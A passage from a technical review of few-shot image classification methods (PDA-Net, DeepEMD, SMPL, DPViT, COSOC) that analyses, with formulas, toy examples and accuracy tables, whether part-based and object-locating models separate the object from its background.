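For each training image, the program takes six random crops, each covering 5% to 14% of the image, and one larger crop as a global view. It computes each small crop's average cosine similarity to a large set of other images (1,024 on miniImageNet) and keeps the crop with the lowest average. A contrastive loss then trains the encoder to make that crop's vector similar to the vector of its own image's global view and different from the vectors of the other images. The reasoning is that a piece of sky or grass resembles many photographs, whereas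 a dog's head distinguishes its photograph from most others.

This selection rule favours whatever is unusual in the dataset as a whole, which is often, but not necessarily, the object. In a photo of a fox in front of a brightly painted mural, the rule could select the mural. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the argument from shared parts, because it scores a wheel that appears in many images as less distinctive than one that appears in few.

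PDA-Net's second stage uses parts of other images to enlarge the support set:

1. The program trains a linear classifier on the support images and applies it to the unlabelled base images, keeping the 1,024 that it assigns to each novel class with the most confidence.
2. At each position in a retrieved image, it computes the score of every class in the task and converts the scores into shares that add up to one.
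3. It averages the image's local features, weighted by the share of the class for which it retrieved the image, and adds the result to the training data for that class.
4. It retrains the classifier on the support images and the added features, treating the labels of the added features as less certain.

A position that suits all the classes equally gets a low share, so the method can discount background that the classes have in common. In one example, a photograph of a ladybird retrieved for the class "ant" contributes mainly its legs and antennae rather than its shell. Background that differs between the classes can still get a high share. If the only fox in the support set stands on snow, the first classifier may retrieve snowy images and give their snow a high share for "fox". The added features would then strengthen the shortcut of using snow to recognize foxes.

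On one-shot tasks from miniImageNet, contrastive training on two global views gave 57.1% accuracy. Using all six small crops raised this to 59.3%, and using only the selected crop raised it to 61.8%. The second stage brought accuracy to 63.8%, or to 62.6% with a simpler attention map in which the classes do not compete. Each figure has a margin of about 0.9 points either way, so the 2.5-point gain from using the selected crop instead of all six is probably real. Chen and colleagues show examples in which lower-scoring crops contain more background, but they do not report how often the selected crop contains the object.

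### DeepEMD: weighting patches by what two images share

DeepEMD compares two images using the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures the least work needed to turn one collection of items into another. In the basic version of DeepEMD, ResNet-12 represents each image as a 5 × 5 grid of vectors. The distance c_ij between vector i of one image and vector j of the other is one minus their cosine similarity. DeepEMD finds the amounts x_ij to match between vectors that minimise Σ c_ij x_ij, with the amounts for each vector adding up to its weight. The similarity of the two images is then Σ (1 − c_ij) x_ij.

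The method learns only the encoder. It first trains an ordinary classifier on the base classes, then continues training on mock one-shot tasks, with the matching procedure as part of the network. For tasks with more shots, it also fits a set of vectors for each class to the support images.

Background can lose influence through the weights. Zhang, Cai and colleagues note that backgrounds in ImageNet often take up more of the picture than the object does, so weighting by area would be a mistake. They also observe that the same thing can be foreground in one task and background in another, which means that no inspection of a single image can settle the question. Their solution is to give each vector u a weight that depends on the other image. If v̄ is the average vector of that image, the weight is

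s = max(u · v̄, 0)

and the program rescales the weights of each image to a fixed total. They call this cross-referencing, and justify it on the grounds that regions which occur in both images are more likely to be the object.

Matching patches did not help without suitable weights. With encoders that had only the first stage of training, one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet was 56.95% when all patches had equal weight, lower than the 58.65% from comparing the average vectors of whole images. Clustering the patches and weighting each cluster by its size gave between 53.6% and 56.9%. Cross-referencing gave 61.13%, but only 55.41% when it weighted all pairs of patches without the optimal matching.

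This is good evidence that shared content should count for more, but the shared content may be the background. In the earlier example, the query shows a fox on grass, and the two support images show a fox on snow and a wolf on grass. If the animal covers a quarter of each image, two patches have similarity 1 when they show the same thing and 0 otherwise, and the weights sum to one, the similarities are as follows.

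| Support image | Equal weights | Cross-referenced weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fox on snow | 0.25 | 1 |
| Wolf on grass | 0.75 | 1 |

Equal weights produce the wrong answer because there is three times as much grass as fox. With cross-referencing, all the weight falls on the fox patches in the first comparison and on the grass patches in the second. Both pairs of images match perfectly, so the classifier has no basis for choosing between them. If the query were a fox on sand, the sand would match nothing and the classifier would choose the fox image. Cross-referencing therefore removes background only when it has no counterpart in the support image. In FewSTAB's most damaging queries, the background did have a counterpart.

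### Black and Souvenir: matching whole segments

The patches in DeepEMD come from a grid that doesn't follow the outlines of things. *Fine-Grained Few-Shot Classification with Part Matching* (Black and Souvenir, 2025) replaces the grid with segments from Grounded-SAM, which outlines the things named in a text prompt. The paper's method, SMPL (Simple Matching Parts Learner), represents each segment by the average of its feature vectors from DINO, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, and adds one vector for the whole image.

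SMPL keeps this encoder fixed and trains only a small transformer that compares the parts. The transformer learns from the class labels of mock few-shot tasks with 5 to 20 classes and one to five shots. Parts from the query and all the support images exchange information, and a summary vector for each class then collects the result from that class's parts. The transformer could give little attention to segments that contain background, but here again it is trained only for classification accuracy.

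Black and Souvenir tested SMPL on a dataset of hotel rooms, in which each class is a hotel and guests took the support and query photographs on different occasions. On 20-way one-shot tasks, the whole-image vector alone reached 37.7% accuracy, the parts alone 48.1%, and the full method 51.5%. The full method still reached 47.3% with segments from superpixels, which group neighbouring pixels of similar colour without recognising anything, so precise outlines added about four points.

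The hotel data are of little use for judging whether a model can separate an object from its background, because a red pillow, a headboard and a patterned seat can all help identify the hotel. The gains on birds are more relevant. On 20-way one-shot tasks from CUB, SMPL reached 82.6%, compared with 76.2% for the next best method with a DINO encoder. But Grounded-SAM brings knowledge of objects from its own training, so only part of this gain can be credited to the parts alone. Black and Souvenir name the dependence on prompted segmentation as a limitation, especially in specialised fields that segmentation programs do not yet cover.

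The methods' main results, in per cent, are not directly comparable.

| Method | Year | Encoder | Tasks | 1 shot | 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConstellationNet | 2021 | Conv-4 | miniImageNet, 5-way | 58.8 | 75.0 |
| ConstellationNet | 2021 | ResNet-12 | miniImageNet, 5-way | 64.9 | 80.0 |
| PDA-Net | 2021 | ResNet-50 | miniImageNet, 5-way | 63.8 | 83.1 |
| DeepEMD, 25 random patches | 2020 | ResNet-12 | miniImageNet, 5-way | 68.8 | 84.1 |
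| SMPL | 2025 | ViT-Base (DINO) | CUB, 20-way | 82.6 | 93.4 |

The five-shot figure for DeepEMD comes from the comparison by Bhatt and colleagues. PDA-Net used larger images (224 × 224 pixels) and a larger network than the other methods tested on miniImageNet, but it used no labels during pretraining. Zhang, Cai and colleagues measured 60.4% accuracy for prototypical networks with ResNet-12 on the one-shot tasks. By 2022, a system of vision transformers without a part dictionary had reached 74.7%.

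### How parts become entangled

Nothing in these training objectives identifies a patch as part of the object. The clustering in ConstellationNet approximately minimises

Σᵢ Σₖ mᵢₖ ‖uᵢ − vₖ‖²

in which every patch i counts equally. If the object covers a quarter of a vision transformer's 14 × 14 grid, it supplies 49 of the 196 patches and the background supplies 147. A dictionary of 64 centres that followed these proportions would spend 48 on background and 16 on the object.

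The split of centres between object and background also depends on how varied the patches are. A clear sky of any size needs only one centre because its patches are nearly identical, while a cluttered street needs many. This is a problem for the argument from repetition, which relies on backgrounds that differ from image to image. Such backgrounds cancel out when the classifier averages the support images, but they also take up more of the dictionary. The small effect of dictionary size on FC100 suggests that a shortage of centres may not be the main problem, at least in deeper networks.

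Many patches also contain both object and background. If an object filled a 7 × 7 block of the 14 × 14 grid, 24 of its 49 patches would lie along its edge, and a real outline would cut through many of them. The 5 × 5 grid of ResNet-12 is much coarser. Even the vector for a patch wholly inside the object includes information from its surroundings, because convolution and attention both combine neighbouring positions. A cluster of such vectors can easily represent "fur next to snow".

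When a background recurs with a class, the classification loss also favours parts that respond to the background. Suppose the training images are half foxes and half wolves, and 80% of each stand on their usual background. A classifier that always gives each class a probability of one half has an average cross-entropy loss of ln 2, about 0.69. One that uses only the background can reach −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, about 0.50. Until the network recognises the animals reliably, a part that responds to snow lowers the loss, and so does a part that responds to foxes and snow together.

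Even after the network has learned both the fox signal and the snow signal, the loss does not favour keeping them in separate parts. Let F be the strength of the fox signal in a patch and S that of the snow signal. Two disentangled parts would respond with F and S, while two entangled parts might respond with F + S and F − S. The next layer can recover F as half the sum of the entangled responses and S as half their difference, so both pairs of parts permit the same predictions and the same loss. This argument applies more to part vectors that the network learns through its loss, as in DPViT, than to the cluster centres of ConstellationNet.

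A part that mixes object and background signals does not prove that the model relies on a shortcut, because later layers may still separate the two. A test with altered backgrounds is more informative. On one such test, Bhatt and colleagues measured a background gap of about 17 points for ConstellationNet.

### Whether attention or matching can discount the background

Defenders of part-based models can accept that a dictionary contains background if a later stage suppresses it. *Relational Embedding for Few-Shot Classification* (Kang, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) describes RENet, which finds patterns within each image and then finds what two images have in common. In one example, the first step reduces the response to a building behind a truck. The example of the second step is less reassuring, because it highlights hands that grip a bar in both images, and the hands are background if the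 label refers to the bar.

RENet and CAN, which both use attention, lost about the same share of their accuracy as the average method on FewSTAB's five-shot tasks from miniImageNet. This result is not evidence that attention protects a classifier from misleading cues.

More recent methods choose or reweight patches before matching them. *Stochastic-based Patch Filtering for Few-Shot Learning* (2025), for example, compares images through a random selection of their patches. Miao, Talavera and colleagues (2026), in *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification*, argue that such methods remain vulnerable because they rely on colour and texture, which can make background look like part of the object. They also note that when every patch in each image is matched to its best counterpart in the other, background patches without a good counterpart lower the overall score. If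 two foxes each cover a quarter of their images and the backgrounds have nothing in common, even a perfect match between the foxes gives a score of only 0.25.

DAFIC, the method of Miao and colleagues, adds an estimate of how far each part of the scene is from the camera. A small network converts this depth map into patch weights, and the model then adds a summary vector of the whole image to every patch. Patches with low weight become nearly identical to one another, which prevents them from producing accidental matches. But the summary vector may itself contain background. The small network also learns its weights from few-shot classification, so it could learn to use depth as a cue where depth happens to correlate with class. By adding depth, Miao and colleagues also give up the idea that shared parts can pick out the object unaided.

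The ablation of DeepEMD's weights comes close to testing whether matching discounts the background, since it changes the weights and keeps the encoder the same. But it used random tasks, in which the background is often a helpful cue. Repeating the ablation on images with swapped backgrounds would be a better test. If matching discounts the background, accuracy should fall less with the learned weights than with equal ones, including when the new background comes from another class in the task.

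Researchers could also measure directly how much of the total weight falls on the object, using hand-drawn object outlines only for evaluation. If the weights were equal across the image, an object covering a quarter of it would receive 25% of the total. A method that picks out the object should give it far more, even when the query and support images share a background.

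## The view that parts need masks to tell object from background

Part dictionaries trained only to cluster patches or classify images get no information about which pixels belong to the object. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the dictionaries need this information, but only as a rough outline and only for part of training.

### The case for masks

Bhatt and colleagues regard background as useful context, so they do not want to remove it from the model entirely. They train the dictionary to represent objects and background with two separate groups of parts, whereas earlier methods altered the backgrounds of training images.

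In their opening illustration, the parts of an ordinary dictionary respond more to a laptop's surroundings than to the laptop. They name two problems with such parts. The model generalises less well from few examples, and a person who inspects the parts to understand a decision sees background instead of parts of the object. Both problems matter in fields such as healthcare, where data are scarce and decisions need explaining.

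They also want the parts to be sparse, meaning only a few account for any one image, and diverse, meaning each captures something different. They think earlier part-based methods guaranteed neither.

DPViT still discovers its individual parts without annotations, but a mask shows where the foreground parts should respond as a group. Bhatt and colleagues therefore compromise. An outside program separates the object from the background, and the model finds the parts within each.

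### From patches to a feature vector

DPViT starts from a small vision transformer with 21 million parameters. If x_i is the vector for patch i and p_k is part vector k, the distance map of that part has the value

D^k_i = x_i · p_k

at patch i. Each patch thus has a list of 64 numbers, one for each part.

A small network expands each list to the length of a patch vector, and an attention layer then processes the lists. The layer computes three vectors from the input at each position i: the query q_i, the key k_i and the value v_i. The output at position i is Σ_j A_ij v_j, where the weights A_ij are the softmax over j of q_i · k_j / √d, and d is the length of q_i. A position whose list shows a good match for an ear can thus gather information from one that matches a tail.

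Bhatt and colleagues call this layer cross-attention. The term usually refers to a layer that takes its queries from one input and its keys and values from another, but they describe theirs as differing from self-attention only in its input. An ordinary self-attention layer works alongside it on the patch vectors, and the network adds the two outputs. Each transformer block does this with its own part dictionary. The additions bring the model to 25 million parameters, or leave it at 21 million if the two kinds of attention layer share parameters, according to their appendix.

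All 64 distance maps, including those of the background parts, enter the cross-attention layer, so the final feature vector can still contain background information. This is consistent with treating background as context, but it means that sorting the parts into two groups doesn't by itself make the classifier ignore the background.

### Two mixtures and a rough mask

DPViT reserves 40 of the 64 part vectors for foreground and the other 24 for background. The two groups differ only in name until the model is trained with masks, which tie one group to the foreground and the other to the background.

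The model combines the distance maps of each group into one map:

L_F = Σ α_k D^k + δ_F, summed over the 40 foreground parts

L_B = Σ β_k D^k + δ_B, summed over the 24 background parts

The weights α_k and β_k are learned, and δ_F and δ_B are random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program enlarges both maps to the size of the image by interpolation, written I(·), and compares them with the foreground mask M_F and the background mask M_B:

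L_mix = ‖I(L_F) − M_F‖₂ + ‖I(L_B) − M_B‖₂

Each term in the loss is the square root of the summed squared differences between a map and its mask. The masks contain only ones and zeros, and the loss uses only the maps from the transformer's last block. Bhatt and colleagues found that applying the loss to every block required more computation and lowered accuracy.

They add the noise to make the mixtures robust to distorted images and badly aligned masks. It isn't clear from the formula how the noise would do this. If the noise is independent of the image, it adds the same amount to the expected squared error whatever the part vectors are, so it doesn't change which part vectors fit the masks best. It also wouldn't correct a mistake that the foreground extractor makes consistently, such as always including the branch under a bird.

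### A worked example with four patches

Suppose an image has four patches, and each patch vector has two numbers, one for fox and one for snow. One patch shows only fox, one lies on the fox's outline, and two show only snow. The mask includes the outline patch in the foreground. The example has one foreground part, with weight α = 1, and no noise.

If the part vector starts as (1, 0.5), it responds to both fox and snow, and its value at the outline patch is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The table shows this part's full map and the map for a part that responds only to fox.

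| Patch | Patch vector (fox, snow) | Mask | Map for part (1, 0.5) | Map for part (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outline | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Snow | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Snow | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The entangled part differs from the mask by 0, −0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, so the foreground term of the loss is √(0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75. The part that responds only to fox differs from the mask only at the outline, by −0.5, so the loss is 0.5.

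Training reaches the lower loss in small steps. Multiplying each patch vector by its difference from the mask and adding up the results gives (−0.125, 0.875). Gradient descent moves the part vector in the opposite direction, so at the start it lowers the snow number seven times as fast as it raises the fox number.

The best part vector for these four patches is about (1.18, 0.09), with a loss of 0.43. A little of the snow response remains because the outline patch contains snow but is labeled foreground in the mask. Even a correct mask can therefore leave a part slightly entangled with the background if the patches are coarse.

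In the real model, the patch vectors also change during training, and by the last block each one has absorbed information from the rest of the image. The mask loss controls where a part responds without necessarily controlling what information is present there. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, found a related problem within objects. In pretrained vision transformers, features from a bird's wing predicted the attributes of its head almost as well as features from the head itself.

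### Why the parts collapse

The mask loss constrains only the sum of the foreground parts. Because the distance maps are dot products, the value of the foreground mixture at patch i, apart from the noise, is

Σ α_k (x_i · p_k) = x_i · (Σ α_k p_k)

The mask loss thus depends on the 40 foreground parts only through their weighted sum, so they act like a single part vector. If that sum fits the masks, the loss is equally low whether the parts are all different or all the same.

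Gradient descent also tends to make the part vectors alike. The mask loss pushes each part vector p_k in the same direction, by an amount proportional to its weight α_k. Over many steps, this shared movement can outweigh the random initial differences between them. When Bhatt and colleagues trained with the mask loss and no other penalty, the maps of different foreground parts became nearly uniform, an effect they call degeneration.

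To prevent it, they add a penalty on the part vectors themselves. If P is the matrix with one part vector in each row, and P_F and P_B are its foreground and background rows, the penalty is

L_Q = λ_s ‖P‖₁ + λ_o [σ(P_F P_Fᵀ − I) + σ(P_B P_Bᵀ − I)]

where I is now the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The coefficients λ_s and λ_o are both 0.5.

The 40 × 40 matrix P_F P_Fᵀ contains the dot products of every pair of foreground part vectors. It equals the identity matrix when the vectors all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The spectral norm σ measures how far the matrix is from the identity. It is the greatest length to which the difference between the two matrices can stretch a unit vector. For two unit part vectors, σ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. For 40 unit vectors, σ is 39 if they are identical and zero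 if they are perpendicular, so penalizing σ discourages the parts from collapsing into the same vector.

The first term of L_Q penalises the absolute values of the numbers in the part vectors and pushes many of them to zero. Alone, it would shrink every part vector to zero, but the spectral penalty opposes this because it is lowest when the vectors have length one. This sparsity isn't quite the kind that Bhatt and colleagues ask for at the outset. A part vector with few non-zero numbers could still respond to every image, and the penalty doesn't directly limit how many parts respond to one image.

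#### Which matrix the penalty uses

Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018) introduced the spectral penalty in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* to make the training of convolutional networks faster and more stable. The usual penalty at the time was the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, where W is a matrix of network weights. Bansal and colleagues object that WᵀW cannot come close to the identity when W has fewer rows than columns. Bhatt and colleagues' part dictionary P has this shape, with 64 rows, one for each part vector, and 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 columns. The usual penalty therefore can't fall below 704 for P, and Bhatt and colleagues reject it as biased.

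The objection is weaker than it looks, because the sum of squares for PᵀP − I is always 704 more than the sum for PPᵀ − I, and a constant difference doesn't affect which part vectors are best.

With the spectral norm, the order of the matrices matters more. For a dictionary of two unit-length part vectors, the spectral norm of PᵀP − I is 1 whether the vectors are perpendicular or identical, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Bhatt and colleagues write PᵀP when they explain the penalty and describe how to compute it, but their formula for the loss uses PPᵀ, which does distinguish them.

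Computing a spectral norm exactly is slow, so Bansal and colleagues estimate it by multiplying a random vector by the matrix several times and measuring how much its length grows. DPViT uses the same method. Bansal and colleagues also found that orthogonality penalties help mainly early in training and can slightly hurt near the end, so they reduced the penalty to zero in stages. Bhatt and colleagues report a single coefficient and no schedule for reducing it.

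#### What the penalties leave open

Perpendicular parts can still mix object with background. In the four-patch example, two perpendicular part vectors of length one could be (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). With weights of 0.71, they add up to (1, 0), the part that responds only to fox. Both parts respond to snow, yet the mask loss and the spectral penalty are as low as they would be for (1, 0) and (0, 1) with weights of 1 and 0. The sparsity term does favour (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose absolute values add up to 2 rather than 2.83. But this works only because the toy patch vectors, unlike real ones, already have separate numbers for fox and snow.

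L_Q also has no term that compares foreground parts with background parts. Only the mask loss distinguishes the two groups in DPViT's first stage.

Aniraj and colleagues doubt that all part vectors should be perpendicular. A bird's head and wing share colours and textures, and a penalty that forces their vectors apart would suppress this shared information. They propose penalising the similarity between the background vector and every foreground vector, then subtracting the average foreground vector from each foreground vector and penalising only the similarity between the remainders. Their objection applies most directly to vectors that summarise what a part looks like in a particular image. DPViT's penalty acts on the fixed part vectors with which the model compares every patch, so it may do less harm.

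### The first training stage

The mask loss and the penalty accompany a general training objective from *iBOT* (2021), which requires no class labels. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different random views of the same image. Each outputs probabilities over a set of categories that the network makes up for itself, 8,192 of them in DPViT. If the teacher's probabilities are t_j and the student's are s_j, the loss is the cross-entropy

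L_cls = −Σ t_j log s_j

which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Gradient descent updates only the student, while the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's past parameters.

The full objective of the first stage is

L_PT = λ_cls L_cls + λ_mix L_mix + L_Q

with λ_cls set to 1. This stage lasts 500 epochs. Matching two views of one image can reward attention to the background as well as to the object, since both views may contain the same snow. The mask loss doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the model to represent snow in the background mixture. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage separates the parts but doesn't make the model insensitive to background.

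### The second training stage

For another 50 epochs, the model trains on pairs of images that differ in their backgrounds. It takes its own foreground map, enlarges it, and multiplies the image x by it pixel by pixel:

x_F = x ⊙ I(L_F)

The teacher receives the whole image x and the student receives x_F. Two new losses make their outputs agree. One is the cross-entropy between their category probabilities, and the other is the cross-entropy between their foreground maps. The first should lead the model to classify an image in the same way with or without its background. The second should help the foreground parts find the object even when the background is missing. The objective is

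L_FT = λ_cls L_cls + L_cls^inv + 0.5 L_p^inv

where L_cls^inv compares the probabilities and L_p^inv the maps. L_cls now takes a supervised form that uses the class labels of the base classes.

The second stage removes background cues less effectively when a class's backgrounds are less varied. If the teacher's output for a fox includes some trace of snow, the student has to predict that trace from the fox alone. When foxes appear on snow, grass and sand, the fox doesn't indicate which background was present, so the student's best prediction is an average in which no background stands out. The teacher's output gradually changes in the same way. But if every fox in the training images stands on snow, the student can match the teacher by learning to associate foxes with snow.

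It also depends on the foreground map, and L_FT no longer includes the mask loss. A map equal to one everywhere would leave the image unchanged and make both agreement losses easy to satisfy. Nothing in the objective directly prevents this, although the second stage starts with a map that the first stage has brought close to the masks, and is ten times shorter than the first.

#### Soft and hard masks

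Multiplying by a foreground map dims the background but may not remove it. With the entangled part from the four-patch example, the snow would keep half its brightness, and even with the best part it would keep 9%.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, identify two reasons a mask can fail to remove background information. A soft mask gives every region some weight, and a mask applied to the network's later features comes too late because those features already contain information from the whole image. They compared early and late masking on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. With correct masks, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 97.2% when the mask was applied to the input and 84.0% when it was applied to late features.

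DPViT's second stage masks the input, which avoids the problem of timing, but the mask is soft and is applied only in training. iFAM, a model by Aniraj and colleagues, uses a hard mask at test time as well. Its first network takes the whole image and assigns each patch to a foreground part or to the background. A second network then classifies the image using only the foreground patches, and its attention layers give all other patches a weight of exactly zero. The first network learns to select patches from class labels and general assumptions about the shapes of parts, without mask labels. iFAM therefore uses a mask to keep background out without needing an existing extractor to produce it.

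### What DPViT needs at each stage

| | First stage | Second stage | Few-shot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough masks | yes | no | no |
| Class labels | none | base classes | support images only |
| Input to the network | random views of whole images | whole image for the teacher, foreground-weighted image for the student | whole image |

ImageNet-9 is an exception because it tests ordinary classification. For this dataset, the model has an extra classification layer and uses class labels in the first stage too.

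At test time, DPViT processes support and query images with the teacher network. The feature vector comes from the class token, an extra vector that the transformer processes alongside the patches to summarise the image. Bhatt and colleagues also found it useful to append an average of the patch vectors, weighted by the class token's attention to each patch. The classifier then compares queries with prototypes as usual.

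The method does not remove the background at test time, so any protection against background cues has to come from what the network learned on the base classes. This limits how well the method can handle a misleading support set.

### The limits that Bhatt and colleagues state

The first limit is that the masks depend on an existing foreground extractor. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of diagnosing disease from tissue lesions, for which no suitable extractor may exist. They say their masks follow *Noise or Signal* (2020), which introduced ImageNet-9. That paper located objects with ImageNet's hand-drawn bounding boxes and GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. The instructions for DPViT's code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *DPViT* (2023), instead use RemBg, a general background-removal package.

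Such a program isn't given the image's label. If a photograph labelled "malamute" shows a dog beside a bicycle, the extractor may include both, and the mask loss would then train the foreground parts to respond to bicycles. Bhatt and colleagues maintain that mistakes in the masks don't affect the learned features, because the features depend only on the image and the masks serve as a weak training signal. They support this with examples in which the foreground mixture finds an object that the mask misses. This is plausible for occasional errors, but the masks still shape the features during training, so the model could learn errors that recur with a class.

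Masks have become easier to obtain for ordinary photographs. In *Object-Centric Cropping for Visual Few-Shot Classification*, Abdali, Boguslawski and colleagues (2025) improved few-shot accuracy with the Segment Anything Model, which outlines an object after a person points to one of its pixels. They also improved it with extractors that need no human input. This weakens the first limit for everyday objects, but not necessarily for tissue lesions.

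Segment quality also matters when the segments are meant to supply the parts. *ProtoMask* (2025) describes a method that takes part prototypes from segments of the image. With one segmentation method, the segments mostly covered large portions of the object instead of consistent small parts, and many prototypes were duplicates. The model still focused more on the object and less on the background than the comparison models did. Coarse masks may therefore be enough to exclude the background even when they don't help distinguish one part from another.

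The second limit is that DPViT doesn't model how parts are arranged or how small parts combine into larger ones. The position encoding of each patch lets the attention layers pick up some of the layout, but none of the losses on the parts depends on whether an ear is above or below a paw. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that adding such relationships would make the model easier to understand. In their slides, they also mention a possible use in generating scene graphs, which describe the objects in an image and how they relate.

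## The view that the object should be located first, without parts

DPViT uses masks to organise its parts, but it still classifies the whole image at test time. A simpler plan is to find the object first and then give an ordinary encoder an image that contains little else. A tight crop around a fox leaves out most of the snow, so the feature vector encodes little background for a part dictionary to separate.

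Locating the object first could also help when the support set is misleading, because a program can search the new task's images for the object. The hand-cropping study by Luo and colleagues suggests how much a program that finds objects well could gain. However, an image may contain several things, and the program has to work out which one the label refers to.

### Finding objects in the training images

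Luo and colleagues model their method, COSOC, on how people find the object in images of an unfamiliar class. Someone who sees several such images looks for a local pattern that most of them share, and takes it to be the object. COSOC imitates this with two algorithms. The Clustering-based Object Seeker (COS) finds objects in the base-class images before the main training, and the Shared Object Concentrator (SOC) finds them in few-shot tasks. Neither needs boxes or masks, but COS uses the class labels of the base images.

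COS compares crops of images, so it needs an encoder that gives similar objects similar feature vectors. Luo and colleagues chose Exemplar. Like PDA-Net, it trains the encoder with a contrastive loss, but it leaves other images of the same class out of the comparison. Exemplar did slightly worse than a cosine classifier on the original miniImageNet test images (61.1% against 62.7% with one shot) but better on the hand-cropped images (70.1% against 66.7%).

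Luo and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning is good at identifying objects. But cropping helped Exemplar by 9.0 points and the cosine classifier by 4.0, so Exemplar handles isolated objects well but is hurt more by their surroundings. This matters less for COS, because many of its crops contain little besides the object. Exemplar's advantage on cropped images was largest for electric guitars (17.3 points), but it did worse on black-footed ferrets and golden retrievers. Luo and colleagues suspect that Exemplar relies more on shape, which varies with viewpoint for animals.

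COS then processes each base class separately:

1. It takes 30 random crops of every image, and Exemplar turns each crop into a feature vector of length one.
2. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, groups all the crops of the class by similarity.
3. An image belongs to a cluster if at least one of its crops does. COS drops any cluster to which fewer than half of the images belong, on the grounds that such a rare pattern is probably background.
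4. Each crop gets a foreground score s = 1 − d/d_max, where d is its distance to the nearest remaining cluster centre and d_max is the largest such distance in the class. COS keeps the three crops with the highest scores in each image.
5. During training, the program draws either the original image or one of its three crops. The original has probability 1 − s_max, where s_max is the highest score, and the crops divide the remaining probability in proportion to their scores.

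For example, if the three scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the network receives the whole image 10% of the time and the crops 40.5%, 27% and 22.5% of the time. If no crop scores highly, the network usually receives the whole image. This limits the harm from a wrong crop, and the network still trains on some full scenes.

The rule for dropping clusters can fail when most images in a class share a background. If eight out of ten fox photographs show snow, a snow cluster can easily include crops from 80% of the images and pass the threshold. Crops of snow would then get high foreground scores. The rule reliably removes only backgrounds that are uncommon in a class, which are the least useful as shortcuts. Luo and colleagues show examples in which COS picks out the object, but they do not test it on classes with a dominant background.

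### Matching crops in a few-shot task

At test time, SOC takes seven random crops of every support and query image. For each class, it looks for a vector ω that has a close match in every support image. If v_kn is the feature vector of crop n from support image k, SOC maximises

Σₖ maxₙ cos(ω, v_kn)

by gradient steps. An exact search for the most similar set of crops, one from each image, would have to consider 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations for a class with five images. SOC then removes the best-matching crop from each image and repeats the search with the rest. The result is a ranked list of seven vectors, ω₁ to ω₇, which starts with the content that the support images share most closely.

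SOC compares a query with this list one pair at a time. It finds the query crop μᵢ and the class vector ωⱼ with the highest value of α^(j−1) cos(μᵢ, ωⱼ), records that value, removes both vectors and continues until none remain. If s₁ to s₇ are the recorded values, the score of the class is

S = Σₙ β^(n−1) sₙ

and the query goes to the class with the highest score. Luo and colleagues set α and β to 0.8. The factor α favours content near the top of the class's list, and β favours pairs that match early. Smaller values concentrate the score on the first few matches, which is risky if those are wrong, while values near one give every crop almost the same influence.

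With one shot, each class has only one support image, so SOC skips the search for content shared between support images and uses the seven crops of that image as they are. Only the comparison with the query can then favour the object over the background. Luo and colleagues compare this case to DeepEMD, which also relies on backgrounds being less alike than objects.

The example of the foxes and wolves shows how much the ranking matters. Suppose the support images show foxes on snow and wolves on grass, and the query is a fox on grass. Each image yields two crops of the animal and five of the background. Two crops have similarity 1 if they show the same thing and 0 otherwise. With one shot, there is no ranking for α to apply to, so the example omits α.

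| Order of the support crops | Score for fox | Score for wolf | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking (one shot) | 1.80 | 3.36 | wolf (wrong) |
| Animals first (five shots) | 1.64 | 1.59 | fox (right) |
| Backgrounds first (five shots) | 0.54 | 2.48 | wolf (wrong) |

In the one-shot task, the fox class gets two perfect matches, worth 1 + 0.8, and the wolf class gets five from the grass. No positive value of β would correct the answer. Ranking the animals first is just enough to outweigh the extra grass. If the backgrounds come first, the wrong class wins by a wider margin than it did without a ranking.

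SOC ranks first whatever looks most alike across the support images. If the images show foxes in different places, that should be the fox. If the foxes all stand on snow, the snow could easily rank first, because two patches of snow tend to look more alike than two foxes in different poses. FewSTAB's tasks have shared attributes of this kind, but Zheng and colleagues did not test COSOC on them.

Random cropping adds another source of error, because SOC can find an object only if one of the seven crops frames it. If each crop had a one in four chance of framing the object well, all seven would miss it in 13% of images. About half the classes with five support images would then include at least one image without a good crop. Luo and colleagues suggest that unsupervised segmentation or detection might be more reliable than random crops.

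COSOC locates the object first and has no fixed dictionary, but like patch-based methods, it represents a class by several local vectors and matches them with those of the query.

### How much each step of COSOC contributes

The table shows the percentage accuracy that Luo and colleagues measured on 5-way miniImageNet tasks, using ResNet-12 and all 64 base classes. Averaging several random crops raises accuracy by itself, so the table separates its effect from those of COS and SOC.

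| Training | Treatment of test images | 1 shot | 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Whole image | 62.67 | 80.22 |
| Ordinary | Average of seven crops | 64.41 | 82.74 |
| Ordinary | SOC | 64.41 | 81.54 |
| COS | Whole image | 65.05 | 81.16 |
| COS | Average of seven crops | 67.23 | 82.79 |
| COS | SOC (the full COSOC) | 69.28 | 85.16 |
| COS | Hand-made crop of the object, then average of seven crops | 72.71 | 87.43 |

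COSOC improves on the ordinary classifier by 6.6 points with one shot and 4.9 with five. When the steps are added in order, COS training contributes 2.4 points to the one-shot gain, averaging over crops 2.2 and SOC 2.1. With five shots, they contribute 0.9, 1.6 and 2.4 points. About a third of the total gain comes from averaging over crops, which does not involve locating anything.

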